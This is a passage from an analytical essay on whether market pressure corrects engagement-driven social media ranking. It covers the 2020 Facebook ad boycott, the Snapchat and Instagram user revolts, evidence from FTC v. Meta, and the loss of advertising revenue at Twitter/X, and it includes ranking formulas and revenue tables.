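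The big brands could have achieved little by themselves. If all of the top 100 had stopped advertising for the whole of July, and nobody had taken their places, Facebook would have lost about $1.1 billion. Its revenue for the quarter would still have been about 15% higher than a year earlier.

### Evidence from a company that stayed

If big bidders left, prices should have fallen for those who remained. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Devaux, 2025) tests this using the accounts of an American skincare brand that kept advertising throughout. It uses difference-in-differences to compare the brand's ads on Facebook and Instagram with its ads on Microsoft's network, which the pandemic also affected but the boycott did not target. From mid-June to the end of August, the price of showing an ad on Facebook and Instagram fell by about 49% relative to Microsoft, and the share of people who clicked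 fell by about 19%.

The fall in clicks is the more interesting result for the market-correction claim. Ads inside the news feed lost more of their effectiveness than ads elsewhere, and Devaux infers that hateful posts put people off the ads beside them. If so, the posts reduced what advertisers got for their money, even if those advertisers didn't care about their reputation. Devaux also found that clicks fell because Facebook showed more of the ads to men, although the brand's customers were mainly women. The share shown to men rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, perhaps because advertisers' sudden departure had disrupted the software that chooses audiences.

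The size of these effects is doubtful. The cost of a click is the price of showing the ad divided by the click rate, so the two falls imply that clicks became about 37% cheaper. But Devaux's separate estimate for the cost of a click corresponds to a rise of about 81%, and the six observations missing from that calculation seem too few to explain the gap. The sample is also small, since it covers only one brand. Zacks reported that the average price per ad across the company fell by 9% in the third quarter, which Facebook attributed to growth in cheaper regions and formats.

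Prices and click rates recovered after 19 August, when Facebook announced that it had removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts linked to hate and conspiracy theories. Devaux attributes the recovery to the removals, but many boycotters had resumed spending that month, and their bids would have raised prices even if Facebook had removed nothing.

### Separating the boycott from the pandemic

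Companies were cutting advertising in 2020 for reasons unrelated to hate speech. In the second quarter, which was mostly before the boycott, Facebook's average price per ad was 21% lower than a year earlier, and the company attributed most of this to the pandemic. Digiday's *As advertisers boycott Facebook, publishers see video ad revenue fall in July* reported that some publishers couldn't tell how much of the fall in their video ad revenue came from the boycott, the pandemic or the usual lull at the start of a quarter.

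Facebook's growth rates give a rough upper limit on the revenue it lost to the boycott. Facebook reported that advertising revenue grew by about 10% in the first three weeks of July, the same rate as in the second quarter. But a weak April had lowered the second-quarter rate. On the earnings call, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg said that growth had been flat in the first weeks of April and had recovered in May and June (Rev, *Facebook FB Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2020). If growth was flat for all of April, it must have averaged about 15% in May and June. A drop from 15% to 10% for all of July, from all causes combined, would have meant about $300 million less revenue.

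| Basis of the estimate | Loss in July 2020 | Share of a month's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 advertisers against July 2019 (Pathmatics) | $30 million | 0.4% |
| The same 12% cut applied to Facebook's own figure for the top 100 | $117 million | 1.6% |
| Sebastian's forecast | $200 million | 2.8% |
| Slowdown since May and June, from all causes | $300 million | 4.2% |

If revenue grew by 10% in July, it must have grown by about 28% in August and September to bring the quarter's growth to 22%. Returning boycotters can explain only a small part of this acceleration, since even $300 million a month would add only about five percentage points. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, credited strong demand from advertisers and the shift to online shopping during the pandemic. The strong quarter therefore doesn't prove that the boycott cost Facebook nothing, because a boom in online shopping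 would have hidden a loss of this size.

Socialbakers, a marketing company, reported at the time that spending on Facebook ads in North America had dropped by 31.6%. AdExchanger dates the drop to the last two weeks of June, and Williamson to the first week of July. The figure is hard to believe, because Facebook's worldwide revenue could hardly have kept growing at 10% if total spending by its North American customers had fallen that much.

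Twitter seems to have suffered more. Its advertising revenue in the last three weeks of June was 15% lower than a year earlier, which Williamson attributes to companies suspending ads in protest at how social platforms handled hate and misinformation. The pandemic was also reducing advertising, so the boycott may not explain the whole fall. But Facebook's revenue grew during the pandemic, and a likely reason for the difference is that Twitter had fewer small advertisers to make up for the suspended ads. The damage to Twitter didn't last either, and its advertising revenue rose by 15% in the third quarter, to $808 million.

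### Share prices

Investors reacted more strongly than customers did. Abril (2020) reported that Facebook's shares fell about 8% in late June as Unilever, Verizon and other large brands joined the boycott. Search Engine Land estimated the loss in market value at roughly $60 billion and reported that the shares had fully recovered by the end of July. That loss was 300 times Sebastian's estimate of the missing revenue, so investors must have feared something worse than a bad month, such as a wider boycott or new regulation.

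Researchers have tested these reactions with event studies, which compare a share's actual return after an announcement with the return that movements in the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Villagra, Monfort and Méndez-Suárez (2021), in *Firm value impact of corporate activism*, found that the boycott had a significant negative effect on Facebook and no effect on the companies that took part. Afego and Alagidede, in *What does corporate social advocacy signal?*, found that American companies gained an average abnormal return of 2.68% in the four days after announcing they would join, but caution that their sample was small. A thesis by Wang (2023) also found gains, which were larger for companies in the organised campaign than for those that acted alone.

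Neither result suggests that investors punished companies for joining. It is less clear whether boycotters lost sales. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Retail Dive that nobody knows how many of the sales credited to Facebook ads would have happened anyway, and that the boycott was a rare chance to see what happens when many companies stop the ads together. But the pandemic reduced the boycotters' revenue at the same time, so their sales don't reliably show the effect of stopping the ads.

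### What activists and the industry obtained

While the coalition was campaigning against Facebook, the advertising industry was negotiating with it through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought large advertisers and their agencies together with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, founded GARM in 2019. Earlier that year, a gunman had used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and advertisers there had responded with their own boycott. GARM operated until 2024.

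In September 2020 GARM published a set of common definitions, the "brand safety floor and suitability framework". The floor defines content that should never carry ads, in categories such as terrorism, hate speech, piracy and explicit sexual material. Above the floor, the framework grades sensitive content by risk, and each advertiser chooses how much risk to accept. Platforms then reported to GARM every year on their performance.

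In *Stop hate for profit*, Hill (2025) compares the two efforts using more than 100 documents and eight interviews with advertisers, activists and industry representatives. The activists obtained a senior civil rights post at Facebook, a team to study bias in its algorithms, the promise of an independent audit and the removal of extremist groups such as the Boogaloo movement. They declared victory, but a year later the coalition called Facebook's progress towards its demands "minimal at best".

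GARM's members got standards that suited established brands. Hill found that the campaign's concern with racism did not carry over into GARM's documents. She also argues that Facebook used GARM as a shield against the coalition's demands, because it could cite its membership as proof that it met advertisers' standards. For example, in its July statement on the boycott, Facebook promised to support advertisers through GARM while continuing to talk to civil rights leaders.

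Many advertisers may have been content with that. Media buyers told Digiday that the larger brands wanted more control over what appeared next to their ads and a way to avoid hateful content. A platform can satisfy such a request by moving the ads, as on YouTube. GARM's standards went somewhat further, since they also measured how effectively platforms removed content that broke the rules. Hill thinks this encouraged platforms to remove too much, including harmless material about sex. Facebook could move ads and remove posts without changing how it ranked the remaining posts.

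### Whether the boycott caused the policy changes

Facebook tightened its rules repeatedly over the following months. In late June it widened its ban on discriminatory ads and said it would label rule-breaking posts that it left up because they were newsworthy. It carried out the mass removals on 19 August and introduced stricter rules for groups on 17 September. By early November Facebook had also banned Holocaust denial, images of blackface and the promotion of stereotypes about Jews.

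The timing of the first changes suggests that the boycott mattered. Facebook announced the labels on 26 June, when the NAACP's *#StopHate Coalition Responds to Facebook's Announcement about Disinformation and Political Misinformation* (2020) already listed Unilever and Verizon among the companies that had left. A month later, Sandberg told investors that Facebook was acting "not because of pressure from advertisers" but because it was right. Her denial is weak evidence, since admitting that Facebook had given in would invite another boycott.

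Facebook was also under other pressure to change its policies. It had begun a civil rights audit in May 2018, two years before the boycott, and the auditors' final report in July 2020 recommended hiring a civil rights leader, Fortune (2020) reported. The coalition counted both the audit and the new position among its successes. A presidential election was approaching, and the protests over Floyd's murder had made employees and the public less tolerant of hateful posts. Hill concludes only that the boycott added to the public criticism that led Facebook to change its policies.

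Lost revenue is the least convincing explanation for the larger changes Facebook made in the autumn, because most boycotters had returned by then and the company had gained about a million advertisers since July. Damage to its reputation is a more plausible explanation. Clorox, which was still boycotting Facebook in November, said that month that the platform's recent action on hate speech was encouraging, but it continued its boycott for the rest of the year.

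Facebook did not change its engagement objective, except that in September it reduced the weight given to the angry reaction, which employees had been seeking since 2019. On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg said that "enabling more of those meaningful social interactions is how we succeed".

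## User revolts at Snapchat in 2018 and Instagram in 2022

When advertisers left Facebook in 2020, others bid for the same ad space. Users are harder to replace, because advertisers pay for space that people see. Snapchat's users protested against a redesign of the app in 2018, and Instagram's users protested in 2022 against a feed full of videos from strangers. Both companies made concessions. Snapchat's main ones lasted, but Instagram was soon showing more recommended video than before.

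### Snapchat separates friends from publishers

Snapchat is an app for sending photos and messages that disappear. Users can also post Stories, sequences of pictures and clips that their friends can watch for 24 hours. Friends' Stories used to share a page with those of celebrities and publishers. In November 2017 Snapchat's owner, Snap, announced that it would separate the two. Chats and Stories from friends went on a page to the left of the camera screen, and everything from publishers and celebrities went on a page to the right. An algorithm sorted the friends' page by how much each user communicated with each friend, instead of putting the latest message first.

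Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, argued that feeds mixing friends with media had served people badly. He warned investors that the redesign would probably disrupt the business in the short term. Like YouTube's managers in 2012, he thought the expected early loss was worth accepting.

Most users received the new version in February 2018, and more than a million people signed a petition against it. On 21 February Kylie Jenner, a television celebrity with a huge following, asked on Twitter whether anyone else had stopped opening Snapchat. Snap lost about $1.3 billion in market value the next day.

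Snap reported an average of 191 million daily users in the first quarter of 2018, 188 million in the second and 186 million in the third, a fall of 2.6% in six months. The second-quarter fall was the first in the company's history, and Spiegel blamed it mainly on people opening the app slightly less often because of the redesign. Revenue still grew by 43% over the year, to about $1.2 billion, though Snap said in the spring that the redesign had made some advertisers nervous. The shares lost more than half their value during 2018, but investors were also worried about slowing growth and competition from Instagram.

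Snap began to undo the redesign that spring, moving friends' Stories back to the right-hand side of the app and returning chats to chronological order. In a memo to staff that autumn, Spiegel wrote that Snap had rushed the redesign and that its biggest mistake had been to make Snapchat a slower way to communicate.

Snapchat's users clearly got the company to reverse a decision by using its product less. The case is much weaker evidence about engagement objectives, because people mostly complained that they could no longer find things, and Spiegel attributed the problem to speed. Ranking may explain part of the decline, since Snap also abandoned the algorithmic order for chats. But the new layout and the new order arrived in the same update, and Snap published no separate test of either.

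The redesign probably does not explain the whole decline in Snapchat's daily users. By the autumn, Snap was losing mainly Android users, whose version of the app had long worked badly. Daily users stayed at 186 million in the last quarter of 2018 and reached 203 million only in the second quarter of 2019, after Snap had rebuilt the Android app and released some very popular face filters. Undoing the worst of the redesign may have stopped the losses, but Snap needed other improvements to grow again.

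### Instagram copies TikTok

Instagram's managers were responding to a rival. The best evidence comes from FTC v. Meta, in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 after a six-week trial, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. His ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), draws on thousands of documents, many of which Meta's employees wrote for planning, not for the trial.

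TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. A year later Meta estimated that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the year-on-year loss in time spent on Instagram. By 2021 Meta thought TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. For Facebook users who had installed TikTok, the estimated reduction was 17–26%. A document for Meta's board predicted that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

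Meta responded with Reels, where an algorithm picks short videos by strangers to show each user. It added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the apps, so Meta earned less when people switched to Reels. TikTok's staff estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta also spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, much of it on computing and on attracting people to make the videos.

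In the summer of 2022 Instagram was testing a full-screen feed that looked like TikTok and adding more recommended posts to the ordinary feed. In late July Jenner and her half-sister Kim Kardashian shared a picture with the slogan "Make Instagram Instagram again", asking the company to stop imitating TikTok and show people photos of their friends. Adam Mosseri, who now ran Instagram and had announced Facebook's shift towards posts from friends and family in 2018, at first defended the changes.

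Two days later he told the newsletter Platformer that Instagram would end the full-screen test and temporarily show fewer recommended posts. He said the test was ending because people were frustrated with the design and the data on how they used it were poor. He was reducing recommendations because Instagram wasn't yet choosing them well enough, and he expected to increase them again once it did.

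So Mosseri never promised a lasting return to friends' posts. The day before his interview, Zuckerberg had told investors that recommended posts made up about 15% of Facebook's feed and slightly more of Instagram's, and that he expected these shares to more than double by the end of 2023. In April 2023, he credited recommendations with raising time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since the launch of Reels. A year later, he said they made up more than half of what people saw on Instagram.

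The district court found that by January 2025, Americans spent 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends. The share of Instagram time spent on friends' content had fallen by more than a third in two years, while the share spent on Reels had more than tripled.

Competition forced Meta to change what it showed people, at considerable short-run cost, but the change pushed Instagram towards the videos its users were protesting against.

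### Why only one retreat lasted

Both companies abandoned designs that reduced usage. Snapchat moved friends' Stories back after people opened the app less often, and Instagram dropped the full-screen feed when its test went badly. Instagram kept recommended videos because they increased usage.

Meta measured this with a holdout test, an A/B test in which most users get a feature and a control group doesn't. According to the ruling, Instagram users with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he could think of nothing else that had raised time spent by nearly as much. A similar test on Facebook gave similar results.

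If visits rose by 10% and total time spent by 48%, the average visit became about 35% longer (1.48 ÷ 1.10 = 1.35). Most of the gain therefore came from people staying longer once they had opened the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self may be responsible for these longer visits. The extra visits and lower churn suggest that many people did value Reels, but much less than the 48% increase in time spent would imply.

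The test also compares Instagram with and without Reels while TikTok was available to everyone. It shows that Reels helped Instagram compete, but not that people were better off once every large app had a similar feed.

Instagram would also have had trouble filling its feed with friends' posts. Mosseri testified that on a given day, only about one user in 30 or 40 posts to the feed, and one in six or seven posts a Story. Most people now share things with friends in private messages. According to an internal presentation, the share of friends' posts was shrinking because friends posted too little, and Instagram's ranking was an unlikely cause.

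That explanation may be incomplete, because ranking could have reduced the supply of friends' posts over several years even if it wasn't hiding the posts that remained. Facebook based its 2018 MSI weights partly on the idea that likes and comments encourage people to post. Someone whose friends rarely see her photos gets fewer responses, so she has less reason to post more of them. A/B tests tend to miss effects this slow.

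Snapchat's users also had better alternatives than Instagram's. Instagram had copied Snapchat's Stories in 2016, so someone annoyed by Snapchat's redesign could do nearly the same thing there. Someone who wanted fewer videos from strangers on Instagram in 2022 had little to gain from moving to TikTok, which showed almost nothing else. Facebook still had friends' posts, but Meta owned it too. Users could therefore more credibly threaten to leave over Snapchat's clumsy layout than over a change that all the large apps were adopting.

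### Where people go when an app is unavailable

FTC v. Meta produced unusually good evidence on whether users have alternatives. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, because people use these four to keep up with friends and family. It put TikTok and YouTube in a separate entertainment market. To test this, the court looked at what people did when one of the apps became costly or disappeared.

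In the experiment that Boasberg found most persuasive, the economist John List, who testified for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and tracked the time they spent on each phone app. After four weeks, he began paying some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. A control group got a fixed weekly payment. Those paid to cut back reduced their time on the app by about two-thirds.

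List then worked out where the time went. Popular apps would receive a large share of any free time, so he divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's phone use before the experiment:

diversion ratio = share of freed time ÷ earlier share of phone time

If someone spent 10% of their phone time on YouTube before and gave it 21% of the time they took from Facebook, YouTube's ratio would be 2.1. A ratio above 1 suggests that people use the app as a substitute for Facebook, rather than just using it as they would have anyway.

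| App that gained time | Ratio for people leaving Facebook | Ratio for people leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

TikTok and YouTube were closer substitutes for Facebook than Snapchat, the largest rival the FTC recognised. But Facebook's closest substitute was Instagram, which Meta also owns. Meta loses much less when a user moves between Facebook and Instagram than when a user leaves for TikTok, so some of the apparent rivalry between apps puts little pressure on the company.

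If people gave up two-thirds of their time on an app for $4 an hour, most of those hours were probably worth less than $4 to them. But the payments were temporary, and some people may have used the app on a computer instead or put off looking at it until the payments ended.

Outages and bans gave a similar picture without any payments:

| Event | Duration | Effect on other apps |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose by 7% |
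| Indian ban on TikTok, 2020 | Nine months of data | Time on Facebook rose by over 60% and on Instagram by 150% |
| Outage of Meta's apps, 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube |
| American shutdown of TikTok, 2025 | About half a day | Time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72% and on Facebook by 10% or 12%, depending on the measure |

The Indian ban is the most useful of these cases because people had time to form new habits. List compared India with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that matched India's usage before the ban. In the control, time on Facebook did not change over the nine months, and time on Instagram rose by about 25%. Instagram time in India was therefore about twice the level the comparison predicts. Instagram was also introducing Reels in 2020, which may explain part of the rise if Indian users got it earlier than others.

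An outage is weak evidence of how people respond when a service gets slightly worse. Someone who can't open Instagram for an afternoon has to do something else, but someone who dislikes the new ranking can put up with it. Boasberg accepted that none of the evidence directly measured the response to a small, lasting decline in quality, which is what matters both in competition law and for a bad engagement objective. He relied instead on the size of the shifts and on the billions Meta had spent to meet the competition.

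### The FTC's reading

The FTC accepts that Reels may compete with TikTok, but says friends' posts remain a separate business in which Meta has no serious rival. In its written argument after the trial, which the ruling quotes, it compared Meta to a town's only supermarket starting to sell pet food. The supermarket would then compete with pet shops, but the pet shops would not compete with it for groceries.

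Boasberg replied that people had been leaving for TikTok before Reels existed, when Meta's apps showed many more posts from friends. In the holdout test, users with Reels also spent less time on the Instagram feed and slightly less on Stories, the places where friends' posts appear. People evidently swap one kind of content for the other. This shows that the two compete for people's time, but TikTok may still be unable to give them what they valued about their friends' posts.

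Another objection concerns the Cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers. Customers then look ready to switch, and a court may conclude that the company faces strong competition when it has already used its full market power. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the equivalent of a higher price is a worse service. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) argues that Boasberg made this mistake. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users whom a company keeps just short of leaving would look equally ready to switch, though they gain almost nothing from the service.

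Boasberg thought the fallacy a minor danger in this case. It would not change which apps were the closest substitutes, and it matters little for outages, which remove an app completely. He also pointed out that the FTC had not shown that Meta was a monopolist in the first place. In his market, which included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent. The FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% if YouTube was excluded, still below the level at which courts usually find a monopoly.

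The FTC appealed, arguing mainly that it only had to prove Meta had a monopoly when it sued in 2020, and that TikTok's growth since then is irrelevant because TikTok "does not meaningfully serve the demand for friends-and-family sharing" (MediaPost, *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). Meta asked the appeals court on 20 August 2026 to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026).

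A week later, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta; the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still seeking a reversal in early October. Boasberg decided only whether Meta has a monopoly now, and left open whether it had one when it bought Instagram in 2012 or when the FTC sued.

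### Usage as a measure of quality

The FTC also argued that Meta had used its power to make its apps worse. It cited the growing number of ads, surveys in which people rated Facebook and Instagram lower over the years, and the decline in friends' posts, which users kept saying they wanted more of. The 2022 protesters had made a similar complaint. Boasberg answered the FTC's argument mainly with evidence of how people behaved.

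On friends' posts, he relied on an experiment in which Facebook showed some users 20% more of their friends' content and others 20% less. Time spent barely changed in either group. He concluded that users' actions told "a different story" from their survey answers, and that they came to the apps for video.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. If friends' posts made up 15% of a feed, a 20% increase would raise their share to only 18%, which many people might not notice. The experiment also measured time spent, not satisfaction. If people say they would prefer more posts from friends and spend the same time on Facebook when they get them, the company could show them more without losing usage. But it would have no commercial reason to do so, and a ranker that maximises time would not favour either feed.

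The evidence on advertising raises a similar difficulty. Facebook shows no ads to a small group of users, and they spend only 7% more time on it than others. Boasberg took this to mean that ads bother people very little. He added that the ads had become more relevant, since people were increasingly likely to buy something after seeing one.

The economists who support the FTC take the 7% to mean that Meta would gain little usage by improving the service, so showing the ads is profitable, which is consistent with monopoly power. The number fits both readings, because users may not mind the ads, or they may mind them and stay because their friends are there. Fewer than 0.01% of European users pay for a version without ads, which favours Boasberg's reading, although people may also refuse to pay for something they are used to getting free.

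Boasberg gave little weight to surveys of what users thought of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's head of survey research testified that they mostly measured the company's reputation, which moved with the news. Ratings rose when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his fortune, and fell furthest after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Ratings also differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. This is a good reason not to use these surveys to judge the feed, but it doesn't apply to surveys about a particular post or video, such as YouTube's.

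He also found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. But he acknowledged that the apps could have improved and still be worse than they would have been with more competition. That possibility is hard to test because nobody can observe the alternative.

The most important finding for the market-correction claim may come from an internal Meta study that Boasberg used against the FTC. The study found no significant and consistent effect of users' opinion of Facebook on how often they posted, commented or liked things, or on how much advertising revenue they brought in. The FTC said that dissatisfied people kept using the apps because they had no alternative, while Boasberg said that the surveys recorded their view of the company and not of its products. On either account, users' opinion of Meta could worsen without a measurable loss of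 business.

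## Advertisers leave Twitter, 2022 to 2026

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. By the spring of 2026 its advertising revenue was about a third of what it had been four years earlier, a far larger loss than YouTube or Facebook had suffered from any boycott. Even so, X did not return to Twitter's earlier policies.

The engagement objective probably had little to do with the loss, so the case is weak evidence on whether bad objectives hurt the companies that use them. It better tests the other half of the market-correction claim, that a company will change course if it loses enough money.

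### What changed after the purchase

Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees in his first week or so, including people who enforced its content rules. In November 2022 he began restoring accounts that the previous management had banned, including Donald Trump's. These decisions affected who could post and what they could post, but did not change the ranker's objective.

Until that month, Twitter gave a free blue check mark to companies, politicians and others whose identity it had confirmed. It then began selling the mark for $8 a month without checking who the buyer was. Within about a day, an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales and resumed them in December.

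Paid verification also raised subscribers' posts in the ranking. In the code that Twitter published in spring 2023, the ranker multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by four for people who followed the account and by two for everyone else. This weakened the engagement objective, because a subscriber's post could outrank one that people were more likely to respond to.

The payments that began in July 2023 are more closely related to the engagement objective. X shared advertising revenue with subscribers who had large audiences, at first based on the ads shown among replies to their posts. A post that started a long argument could therefore earn more than one that people enjoyed but didn't reply to. In late 2024, X switched to paying for engagement from other subscribers. Both rules gave authors a financial incentive to seek reactions that the ranker already counted. Musk recognized part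 of the danger, and in October 2023 he stopped payments for posts that users had corrected through Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading claims.

Platformer reported that in February 2023 Twitter engineers raised the ranking of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. If the report is right, Musk overrode the engagement objective for his own account.

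### What advertisers were reacting to

General Motors paused its ads the day after Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, and Volkswagen, General Mills and Pfizer did the same within about a week. They were responding to the change of owner, the staff cuts and uncertainty about what Twitter would allow, not to a new ranking, because Musk had not yet introduced one. Musk blamed activists for pressing companies to leave. Twitter lost about half of its advertising revenue within a year of the purchase, according to MediaPost's *X Reportedly Has First Major Revenue Hike Under Musk*.

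A second group of companies left in November 2023. Musk had endorsed a post accusing Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. A day later Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, published screenshots of big companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. IBM, Apple, Disney and others suspended their advertising. X sued Media Matters, arguing that it had engineered the pairings by following extremist accounts and refreshing the feed until the ads appeared. At a conference later that month, Musk apologised for his post but told the departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he did not want them back.

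Recommendations may have contributed to the second departure, since a ranker that promotes hateful posts increases the chance that an ad will appear next to one. But Musk's endorsement would have alarmed advertisers however X ranked posts, even if it had replaced its engagement objective with a perfect measure of users' satisfaction.

### What the ranker rewarded

Musk inherited the engagement objective. Twitter had been ranking its main feed by predicted engagement since 2016, and in January 2023 it named the ranked feed "For You" and put it ahead of the chronological one. The code published that spring came with the weights, so outsiders could see the objective directly, which they could do with Facebook only after a leak. In simplified form:

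score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author responds to) − 74 × P(negative feedback) − 369 × P(report) + …

Negative feedback here means muting or blocking the author, or asking to see fewer similar posts. A reply counts as much as 27 likes, close to the 30 likes that Facebook assigned to a significant comment in 2018.

The large negative weights could offset this. With the same invented chances of a like, a comment and a reshare as in the Facebook example, the garden photo scores 0.29 and the call to ban dogs from the beach scores 0.71. If 0.6% of the people who see the post about dogs mute its author or ask to see less of it, its score falls to about 0.27 and the garden photo ranks first. One report for every 850 viewers would have a similar effect.

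An author can undo that protection by arguing back. If 2% of viewers write a reply that the dog post's author responds to, the post gains another 1.5 points, and about 2.6% of viewers would then have to object to it before the garden post ranked higher. Few people who enjoy an argument mute the other person, so the negative weights work best against posts that annoy people too little to make them reply.

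*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) tested the effects of Twitter's engagement-based ranking. Participants rated posts that the ranker had chosen for them and posts from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The ranker's posts were more emotionally charged and more polarising than those in the chronological feed. They were also a poor match for what participants said they wanted to see, particularly on politics. Immorlica and colleagues used the same survey to check their model of clickbait.

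In Twitter's internal A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people had spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A company that judged its feed by usage would therefore have kept the ranked feed and seen no loss to correct. Facebook found a similar conflict between usage and users' ratings when it muted political posts.

The same researchers examined a feed that ranks posts by users' stated preferences. It contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but it might also show people more of what they already believe, because people tend to ask for posts from their own side. The comparison used posts that participants had already rated, so it cannot show whether they would use such a feed more or less over several months.

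In 2023, after the purchase, Germain Gauthier and three other economists randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed engaged more, and their opinions on some political questions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activists they had found through the ranked feed. Measures of usage would not record an effect on opinion that lasts after someone leaves the ranked feed, whether it is harmful or beneficial.

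### Two-thirds of the advertising

Twitter stopped publishing its results when Musk took it private. Its figures became public again because Twitter, now called X, became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which sold shares to the public in 2026. Engadget's *We just got our first real look* compares SpaceX's first quarterly results as a public company with Twitter's last. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals in Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) gives the figures for the first quarter of 2025.

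| Quarter | Advertising revenue | Compared with April–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | $1,080 million | – |
| January–March 2025 | $444 million | −59% |
| April–June 2025 | $426 million | −61% |
| January–March 2026 | $343 million | −68% |
| April–June 2026 | $367 million | −66% |

Twitter's annual advertising revenue fell from $4.5 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, then recovered slightly to $1.8 billion in 2025. A weak market for online advertising may explain some of the early fall, since other companies also suffered in late 2022. It cannot explain the rest, because Google's and Meta's advertising revenue grew strongly afterwards.

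The recovery fell short of expectations from spring 2025. Fortune reported then that investor materials showed advertising growing by 4%, and cited a forecast of $2.26 billion for the year. X earned over $400 million less than that. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59 million, or 14%, lower than a year earlier.

SpaceX attributed the decline in the first half of 2026 to its move to a new advertising system, which it said had briefly disrupted sales. Techdirt, a persistent critic of Musk, finds this suspicious because the chief financial officer also credited the new system with the improvement between the first and second quarters. Both claims could be true, because the year-on-year fall narrowed from 23% to 14%, as it would if the disruption was wearing off. But a disruption in 2026 does not explain the much larger loss X had suffered by 2024.

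According to Engadget, X's head of advertising said in January 2026 that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned, some with bigger budgets than before the purchase. The number of returning advertisers is a poor measure of recovery because it ignores how much each one spends. A company that cut its spending by 98%, from $10 million a year to $200,000, would still count as having returned. With revenue down by two-thirds, most of the returning companies must be spending much less, unless smaller advertisers left in very large numbers.

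There is no comparable sign that users left. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in May, reports about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, as of March 2026. That total includes people who use only Grok. SpaceX reports that about 117 million of these users used Grok's features, but many of them did so inside X. Social Media Today treats all 550 million as X users and points out that even this is less than the 600 million the company had been claiming.

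Neither number can be compared with Twitter's old one. In mid-2022 Twitter reported 238 million daily users, counting only people to whom it could show ads. The new figure includes people who open X once a month, who would rarely have appeared in the old one.

Posting data are just as hard to compare. X said in 2023 that users made 500 million posts a day, about 300 million of them reposts and quotes. The prospectus gives 350 million. Activity has fallen by 30% if the new figure includes reposts and quotes, but risen by 75% if it excludes them.

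### How the company responded

Musk has often said that he wants X to maximise "unregretted" time, which he expressed as user-minutes in December 2022 and later as user-seconds. This goal directly addresses the main weakness of watch time, which also counts time people regret, and is close to what YouTube tries to estimate with its surveys. In January 2025 he wrote that X was pushing too much negativity, which increased the total time people spent on it but not their unregretted time, and promised to change the algorithm.

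It is much less clear that X changed what it measured. In January 2026 it published the code of a new ranker built on the technology behind Grok. The ranker learns which features of a post matter, but it still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies, reposts and time spent, with deductions for predicted blocks, mutes and reports. X left the weights out of that release, so outsiders could not tell whether replies still counted for 27 times as much as likes. The published formula doesn't include any survey of whether users regret their time on X, although blocks and mutes are crude signs of regret.

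In the prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it intends to raise X's revenue by "increasing engagement across our users", selling more subscriptions and earning more from ads per user, according to Social Media Today. The plan does not include reducing regret. A company can try to increase engagement and reduce regret together, but the two goals can conflict.

Subscriptions were meant to make X less dependent on advertisers. By early 2026 about 4.4 million people were paying for X's premium service, fewer than 1% of its users. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions together rose by $365 million in 2025, equal to about a seventh of the $2.7 billion fall in annual advertising revenue since 2021. X's total revenue was growing again by late 2025. MediaPost, citing Bloomberg, reported revenue of $752 million for the third quarter, up 17% from a year earlier.

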